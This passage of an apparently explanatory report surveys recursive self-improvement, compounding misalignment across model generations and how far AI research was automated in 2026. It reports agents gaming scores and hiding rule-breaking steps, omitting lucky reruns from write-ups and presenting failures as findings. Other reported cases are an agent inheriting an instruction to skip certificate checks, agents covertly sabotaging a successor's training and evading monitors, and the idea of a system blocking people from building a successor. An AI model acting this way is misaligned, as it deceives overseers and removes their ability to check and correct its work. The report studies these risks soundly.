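| One, independent | 0.1% | 98% | 95% |
| Two, independent | 0.01% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| One, with the shared blind spot | 0.55% | 90% | 76% |
| Two, with the same blind spot | 0.505% | 90% | 78% |

A second check removes most of the remaining risk if it is independent of the first. One with the same blind spot hardly helps, and may do harm if it makes people more confident. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that switching to a different verifier does not ensure independence, because the two verifiers may share systematic blind spots. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so using another company's model as the checker may help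 less than hoped.

Catching nine lapses in ten is ambitious. Pu and colleagues describe a trial of TeSearch, a method for assembling compact sets of tests for a coding agent. Its tests rejected about 60% of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, while the tests that came with the code rejected 25%. Misalignment is different from a change in behaviour and ought to be harder to detect. If independent checks caught 60% of lapses in the worked example, 82% of chains would be sound after 50 generations.

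### Trusting a successor

Some theorists have looked for a firmer basis for trust than a catch rate. Pu and colleagues cite 2013 work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on how an agent might justify trusting a successor it cannot fully simulate. An agent cannot expect to predict everything a much more capable successor will do, so its trust has to rest on general reasoning about how the successor makes decisions.

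An agent could choose to build a successor only after proving that whatever the successor does will serve the agent's goal. If the successor also acts only on what it can prove from the same axioms, the agent has to establish that anything provable from those axioms is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot in general establish that about itself. The agent can vouch for a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, but then each generation must use weaker axioms than the one before, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

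Later work offers ways around the problem under particular assumptions. The obstacle does not limit today's developers, because they do not prove their models safe, and the theory is only an analogy for neural networks. Still, it gives reason to doubt that trust between generations would arise automatically if the systems were logical enough.

### What studies have found about inherited faults

Gong and colleagues explain how an ordinary fault in one model can pass to the next. Two coding agents each find a way round a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for finishing the task and uses it again. A model trained on the second agent's work may then learn the same trick. Selection between candidate updates can make the problem worse, even if nobody intends it. If one update misbehaves 10% of the time and another 30%,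 choosing between them only by how many tasks they finish may consistently pick the one that misbehaves more.

The clearest direct evidence in the survey by Pu and colleagues is an experiment by Roesner and Kohno. They used Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent can rewrite both its own method of making improvements and a second agent that does the tasks. Roesner and Kohno contaminated the benchmark with tasks in which websites used security certificates that no outside authority had vouched for. The improving agent then added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. In the tested run, the instruction disappeared only when the benchmark explicitly penalised the weakness.

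So removing the source of a fault may not remove the fault, but people can repair an inherited fault if they know what to test for. The experiment involved a written instruction, which is much easier to find than a tendency spread across a model's weights. The instruction changed how the agent did its tasks, but the experiment did not show any change in how the system made improvements.

The checks themselves can become less reliable. In another study that Pu and colleagues describe, a set of skills evolved together with the evaluator that judged them. Without fixed reference points, one of the evaluator's measures came to pass almost everything, so a developer watching only that measure would have seen steady success.

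Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned system could deliberately "poison" its successor. Zhou and Sehwag, whose work Pu and colleagues also report, tested whether this is feasible by having AI agents try to covertly sabotage the training of a successor model. Some attacks succeeded without hurting performance on the assigned task. Monitors caught more attacks when they could read the agents' reasoning, but they still missed some. Because the researchers had the agents attempt sabotage, the results provide little evidence about whether an agent would try it on its own.

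Other evidence is less direct. Gong and colleagues cite research in which experimenters deliberately trained hidden behaviours into models and the behaviours survived later safety training. They also cite a study in which one model passed a trait to another through generated data that did not appear to mention it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Faults can therefore survive or spread through a single step of training, but Gong and colleagues stress that this does not show they build up over many steps. Similar faults in several successors do not prove inheritance either, because the successors may have learned from the same flawed data.

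The chains researchers have studied are also short or simple. One system in the survey by Pu and colleagues went through 15 rounds of editing its own code, and another through two rounds of training. Such studies have measured gains in ability far more often than whether safety lasted. Anthropic's warning that rare misalignment could compound across generations is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the most capable models.

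### Letting AI do the alignment research

If people can't keep up, the obvious hope is that AI systems can do the alignment research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that they can. In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in small AI models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results.

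The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test that the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their proposals covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after a little over six hours of searching on average. Other agents that started from the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

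Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model scored close to the released model on the same ten failures. If each AI system trained the next, every generation would need a step like this.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people was uneven. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The monitor that approved the agents' code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic adds that the study did not test whether the improvements last through extensive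 reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters a great deal in a self-improving chain, because developers use such training to make models more capable.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that the hardest parts of alignment research can't be measured this way. Developers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm just to see what happens, so they have to use indirect tests and judge what the results mean. Human judgement of those results may be systematically wrong, even if no AI system is sabotaging the research.

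Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI to be harder to spot than mistakes by people. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones the reviewers miss. Some will be errors that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so alert the model that it is being tested. The agents will also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and might eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

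Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose researchers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in a thousand. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless as evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or fifty times higher. An agent that wrote all ten papers might well overlook the assumption they share.

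Most sciences correct such errors eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can count on this, because the correction might come only after a misaligned system is already in use. Their doubt seems right for a system that could do irreversible harm, but less so for current models. Their misbehaviour is often easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues accept, and developers learn from it.

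They see two ways forward. Developers could train agents on questions whose answers people can check and hope that good judgement carries over, but they would need a way to tell whether it had. They could also break hard questions into parts that people can judge, although existing methods do not deal well with evidence that shares hidden assumptions. Neither approach is ready, which is a strong argument against relying on automated alignment research alone. But this does not show that developers would do better without such research, particularly if AI is speeding up the rest of AI research anyway.

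Conitzer welcomes some help from AI but objects to handing over all of the alignment work, because people would get no second chance to correct mistakes. A possible exception is a system that could faithfully simulate the people it would otherwise consult, but this is not feasible today. He also points out that the last two years have brought safety failures that researchers may not have clearly anticipated, such as models that reason their way out of their safety training. People found these failures because they were still involved. Conitzer calls relying on an automated alignment process a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt, though he thinks it would be better than nothing.

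### The hopeful case

Alignment can also improve along the chain. Today's models make mistakes and sometimes cheat, but they mostly try to do what people ask, so the first model in the chain may be fairly well aligned. Anthropic suggests that later models could be aligned well enough, and be good enough at research, to find solutions that people have not. A system that pursues a goal has an interest in its successor sharing that goal, so an aligned system has a reason to help align the next one carefully. But a slightly misaligned system has the same reason to pass on its own goals.

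Better systems might also repair faults they inherit, which the calculation of 0.99ⁿ leaves out. Suppose each sound generation still has a 1% chance of producing a faulty successor, but each faulty generation has a 10% chance that its successor will be sound again, because someone finds and fixes the problem. After 50 generations, about 91% of chains are then sound instead of 61%, and the share stays there however long they continue. Even a modest ability to repair faults therefore helps a great deal, provided the faulty generation does no permanent harm first and does not block the repair.

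A little evidence suggests that safety can improve over successive rounds. Pu and colleagues describe a method called ReSI. Among the updates that keep the model sufficiently helpful and good at following instructions, it picks the one with the largest gain in safety. The results are encouraging, but the four models in the study went through only one to three rounds each, which is far from a long chain in which the systems also become much more capable.

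Anthropic also raises the possibility that models could be wise enough to halt development if they cannot solve the alignment problem. Such a refusal would be valuable evidence, because it would come from the system that knew most about the work. People would still have to decide whether to believe it, and a competitor might continue anyway. A system could decline to build its successor and still let people correct it, shut it down or give the job to someone else. If it also stopped them from building the successor, it would take control from them, even if it was right about the danger.

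## How much of AI development is automated

The strength of the feedback loop today depends on how much of the research AI systems do, and which parts. People use "automated" for three different situations. With AI assistance, people do the research and AI makes them faster. When AI automates most tasks, agents carry out whole pieces of work while people choose the goals and judge the results. In a closed loop, an AI system develops its successor with no human contribution. Only a closed loop is recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense, but people could lose track of the work well before the loop closes.

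A company can be at different stages in different kinds of work, so no single percentage can describe how much of its AI development is automated. Epoch AI has divided frontier AI development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Most published measurements cover only a few of these tasks, mainly coding and running experiments.

### Code and productivity

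As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may slightly understate Claude's share of merged code, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's code and ordinary programs generate some of the code not attributed to Claude.

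This figure is good evidence that AI assists engineers, but it doesn't measure how much further automation has gone. It would be the same whether an engineer specified every function or gave an agent a vague goal and left it to work unsupervised.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a July note, a researcher at METR (2026) suggests several reasons. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same job. People may also use AI because they enjoy it, or to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which might be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer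 in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic lists them as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the four years don't count as time saved.

Even a real eightfold gain in coding would speed up research by much less, because the other work would take as long as before. If coding takes 40% of the time on a project, the project would finish only about 1.5 times as fast.

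An alternative to counting lines of code is to ask staff how much more they produce with AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

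It is also unclear how much a productivity gain speeds up overall AI progress, because progress depends on compute as well as labour. According to the METR note, Anthropic put its overall speed-up at "well short of" double, and estimated that doubling the pace this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. The METR researcher guesses 3.5 times, and in July thought Anthropic could reach that within a year or so.

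If either guess is roughly right, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic to nearly twice its old pace or more. So either the staff overestimated their gains or the company underestimates how much such gains speed up its progress. The first seems more likely, because people usually overestimate gains like these, but nobody outside Anthropic has the data to check.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested the speed-up from better AI in an experiment, which can be more reliable than a poll. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a pilot on one task, and it compared only these two models, so it doesn't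 measure the benefit of using AI over working without it.

### Handing over whole tasks

In some of Anthropic's other tests, the model works without human help. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

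Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Comparing models is more informative. On this narrow task, models went from slightly worse than a skilled person to far better within a year, although a person had already decided what to improve and how to measure it.

In another study, Anthropic gave agents more freedom, letting them propose the hypotheses and design every experiment. The agents worked on how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The worst expected result was the weak model's own performance, and the best was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these in a week. A team of agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

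This is the strongest result in favour of automated research, since the agents did almost all the work between choosing a question and reporting an answer. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. The transfer problem matters for self-improvement because a method that works only on small models doesn't help build a successor.

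Tests like these measure agents' abilities, but not how much of the real work they do. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures from September 2026, which show that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) adds that AI collaborates on 90% of the work, and that critics see this as coding automation rather than a step towards runaway AI.

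The rise is large for five months and is direct evidence that Anthropic is moving from using AI as an assistant towards automating most tasks. It does not mean that AI produces a quarter of Anthropic's progress, because people presumably hand over the work that is easiest to hand over, and the remaining three-quarters may include most of what determines whether a new model is good.

OpenAI's account is similar. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a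 day at the prices customers pay.

Running time and spending measure effort rather than results. OpenAI also reports that each experimenter was running more experiments than ever, but its supply of compute had grown too. Its most useful figure is that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the ones that agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention.

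High-level planning remained a minimal share of the text the agents produced. This suggests that people still set the direction, as OpenAI says they do, but the evidence is limited because agents could have a lot of influence on plans while writing little about them. A decision to switch from one line of research to another takes a sentence, while the code that follows may take thousands of lines.

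In November, OpenAI published an update titled *The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents now finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Researchers probably delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, so agents may finish a smaller share of all research tasks of that length. Results also vary greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

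### Research without a fixed target

To fully automate AI development, AI systems would have to do the work that people still do themselves, such as deciding which experiments are worth running and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic has tried to measure part of this using 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time.

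Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so a suggestion had an advantage just by being different. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A system that ran its own project would need to tell these two situations apart, which the test doesn't measure. The improvement from 51% to 64% shows only that newer models are better at suggesting alternatives when the researcher has chosen badly.

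Most tests of automated research score agents on a number that a program can check. The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference. One automated system has had a paper pass peer review at a workshop, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this proves little. When NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those that are accepted.

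Kirgis and colleagues found two research teams with papers that were not yet public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of AI use and further compute for experiments. The original researchers graded the resulting papers as they would a conference submission. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all of the engineering without help. They also proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken, so a lack of ideas was not the main problem. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented the failures as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by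 adding caveats to the text instead of running better experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. A second attempt at one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, had nearly all the same faults, which makes it less likely that the set-up caused them.

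AI agents did badly in Epoch AI's test even though it had a fixed target. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on AI chips, without internet access, to invent a training method better than a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

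Both models also reran almost identical training runs until one scored well by luck. Their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. An automated researcher that exaggerates creates work for people, who must check every result. Exaggeration would be worse in a closed loop, where nobody checks the results.

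Epoch then tried newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it, but neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1 fully solved the task. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. AI therefore still struggles both to come up with research ideas and to carry out unfamiliar ones well enough to show that they work.

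Epoch used only one invention for comparison, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Both studies are good evidence that the loop was not closed in 2026, but they are less useful for estimating when it might close.

### Google DeepMind's measurements

Another approach is to look at the pace of progress instead of at tasks. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

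If AI writes most of a company's code and progress is no faster than before, that is strong evidence against using code volume to measure self-improvement. But steady progress doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. If new ideas get harder to find, as they do in the growth equation, a company may need more and more research labour just to keep its pace, and AI could have been supplying that labour.

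Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, later gave a different impression in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement (in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This is compatible with the October report if AI has become an important input without yet raising the overall pace, or if something changed in the weeks between the two statements. The October report deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's judgement because it gave figures, at least until DeepMind publishes newer measurements.

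### Why the measurements point different ways

The amount of code written indicates how much AI does in one stage of AI development. Because writing code now takes little effort, the amount rises quickly even if the extra code doesn't achieve much.

The length of tasks that AI can complete is a better measure, because longer tasks require an agent to plan and recover from its mistakes. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. But these figures are time horizons, the task lengths at which an agent succeeds only half of the time, and METR measured them on tasks where success is easy to check.

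Research judgement improves more slowly than coding skill, or at least nobody has shown that it improves as fast. This may be partly because developers can reward a model thousands of times for code that passes a test, whereas it may take a year to find out whether choosing one research programme over another was right.

The tests also differ in how much room they leave for easy gains. The code in Anthropic's speed test was far from optimal, so persistent trial and error worked. Epoch started its agents from a strong method that already included most of the obvious improvements. Frontier AI development probably includes plenty of both kinds of work. If trial and error produces most progress, as Anthropic argues, AI could speed up development considerably while failing tests like Epoch's.

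All of this is getting harder to measure. Mythos Preview completed tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tests can measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) did not consider any of its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Anthropic faced a similar problem in February, when it had to show that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Such a survey is weak evidence for deciding whether a model is safe to use, and better models will reach the top of the remaining tests too.

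### Forecasts for closing the loop

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described a system that would make a better version of itself "completely autonomously" if someone told it to.

Clark (2026) bases his forecast in *Automating AI Research* largely on how rapidly AI has improved at software engineering. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, which is about as high as the test can reliably measure. Most people he meets at the leading companies now code entirely through AI. He conceded in his newsletter, Import AI, that there is little evidence that AI can produce the rare insights that change a whole field. His forecast therefore depends on whether building a successor requires such insights. It may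 not, because a system could build a somewhat better version of itself by doing ordinary engineering very well.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It means a researcher that works under human supervision, so the company could meet its goal and still have people choosing the research questions.

Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the length of task that AI can complete, which on METR's measure has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete projects that take an expert several months. The result depends heavily on the doubling rate. Starting from 16-hour tasks in April 2026, doubling every four months would bring the length to about 1,450 hours by June 2028, or roughly eight months of full-time work. Doubling every seven months, as in earlier years, would bring it to only about 210 hours, or five weeks.

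Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative. The extrapolations also depend on the assumption that a long research project is just a longer version of the tasks in the tests. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents were able to keep working but stopped pursuing the right question on the first day. If that is typical, agents might work for months and still not produce good research.

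These dates are close together but refer to different milestones. If a supervised AI researcher arrived in early 2028, the loop could close that year, in 2035 or never. The supervised stage may be more important to watch for human control, because that is when people decide what they will keep checking.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

The people who do this work also disagree about it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

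Seventeen participants expected AI to become good at coding first and then gradually take over research. Beyond that point, researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, though 16 transcripts include some doubt about explosive growth, usually on technical grounds such as limited compute.

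Each side offered reasons why the other disagreed. People from the companies said that they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics pointed to the history of broken promises about AI, and sceptics noted that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Some company researchers added that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Both sides' explanations are plausible, so a researcher's opinion may partly reflect where they work. Company researchers do know more about recent systems, but this is a better reason to trust them about what AI can do now than about how far the trend will go.

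Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad, since AI can easily generate ideas. One doctoral student thought even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise an important idea in advance, and that models would learn what is typical in their data instead of what is exceptional.

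These interviews are a poor guide to what the field as a whole believes. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They chose whom to invite partly through personal contacts and partly for having worked on the subject. One person devised the categories for sorting the answers. The interviews also took place before most of the measurements from 2026.

Those measurements have supported parts of both positions. Some participants had described AI systems that could do one or two hours of software engineering, and expected later systems to handle research projects of 40 hours or more. Within eight months, Mythos Preview was completing 16-hour tasks, so the company researchers' confidence about engineering looks justified. The academics' doubts about judgement have also held up, because the agents in both the Kirgis and Epoch studies misjudged or misrepresented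 their own results.

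## Imminence: the case that loss of control is not near

Researchers who call loss of control a distant prospect may mean that it cannot happen, that it is decades away, that today's systems are too weak to cause it, or that it would not follow soon after AI systems took over AI research. Each claim needs its own evidence, and most critics make only one or two of them.

Few critics say that loss of control is impossible. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest, because they think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. But they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, and that people could lose control of AI systems that gained enough power. Their main claim is that the large economic and social effects of AI are likely to take decades.

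In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun says that attempts to get existing AI models to train and improve other models have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert and the futurist Ramez Naam accept that AI is already helping to improve itself, but doubt that this will lead to runaway progress.

### Friction in the loop

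Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay for the newsletter Interconnects, that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, a bigger improvement from each cycle, and no loss of efficiency as the loop runs. He expects friction to break all three assumptions, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in retrospect.

Part of the friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. An agent can keep adjusting a training program until one score improves, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He also remembers the excitement about "AutoML", a set of methods for automatically finding better model designs, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022,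 but it never changed his job.

Each additional agent also helps less. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and somebody has to give them work. Lambert says a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, and that some people can still get more out of 30 or 40. Few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. With 400 tasks in an eight-hour day, the researcher would have 72 seconds to set and check each one.

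The last source of friction is the company itself, because its leaders decide which projects get chips and money. Lambert thinks they are unlikely to set aside billions of dollars of compute for AI systems to experiment with on their own. He does expect "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, but not a fast takeoff.

Much of this friction comes from relying on people, and it lasts only as long as companies keep them in the process. A company whose researchers cannot supervise 400 agents could run fewer agents or have another AI system supervise them. The second choice removes the bottleneck, but also most of the human oversight. Lambert's argument is therefore a good reason to expect slower progress while people do the supervising, but a weaker reason to expect that companies will keep them in that role.

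Some new evidence also points to acceleration. Anthropic gave METR access to extensive non-public data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the last year as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Outsiders can't properly check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

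A single doubling fits Lambert's view, since he predicted a burst of rapid gains as companies applied AI to the easier parts of the work. Repeated doublings without a matching increase in compute would be much harder for him to explain.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), Naam estimates that the feedback loop in AI self-improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He also argues that keeping up the present pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

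Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall, of less than a factor of two, but they used a fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic, which they thought was too high. If the rest of their numbers are right, Naam's shortfall of five to ten times would mean that AI had made the staff only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That gain is hard to reconcile with METR's later estimate, because overall progress normally speeds up by less than productivity does. The loop may still be too weak to sustain itself, but Naam's range now looks rather pessimistic.

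Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about it and doubts the question matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an intelligence explosion.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but took a long time to spread. They treat the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations as separate stages. Even a sudden leap in methods would still have to pass through the other two stages, which are slower.

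Their examples show why those stages are slow. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. Self-driving cars improve through a feedback loop much like the one the program AlphaZero used to learn games, but the process has taken over two decades instead of hours because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests relied on information that came too late to be useful.

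Narayanan and Kapoor also object to how people reason about intelligence. They argue that control depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people have always gained power by using tools. They think AI systems should be compared with people who use AI, and they expect AI to have a large advantage in relatively few real tasks. For instance, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

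Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore focus safety efforts on stopping capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power, whereas people who worry about superintelligence usually assume that a very capable system will become powerful, and so focus on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would use audits, monitoring, tight limits on access, automatic cut-offs, and designs that make actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every action, since that person would either start approving actions without scrutiny or lose out to a less careful competitor.

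They think the market will mostly support this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind.

The argument is convincing for hospitals and roads, but much less so for the companies that build AI, because they adopt their own models without any of the usual delay. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the risk comes from deployment and consider the speed of methods research largely irrelevant. But a developer's internal use is also a kind of deployment, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Market discipline is limited too, because customers punish only the errors they notice, and a model with a well-hidden fault might sell very well.

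Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. It also calls "deeply wrong" their view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, though it allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. People would then keep formal authority over companies they no longer really ran, which is close to what others call passive loss of control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

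Narayanan's more recent position is closer to his opponents' than the 2025 essay might suggest. In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI could do with little supervision. Narayanan responded that delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are all different. The top level on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%, and even that level seemed to describe full autonomy on single tasks, not an AI system building its own successor.

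He gives two reasons for expecting no sudden change as the numbers rise. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether the users of their software are better off. In science, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

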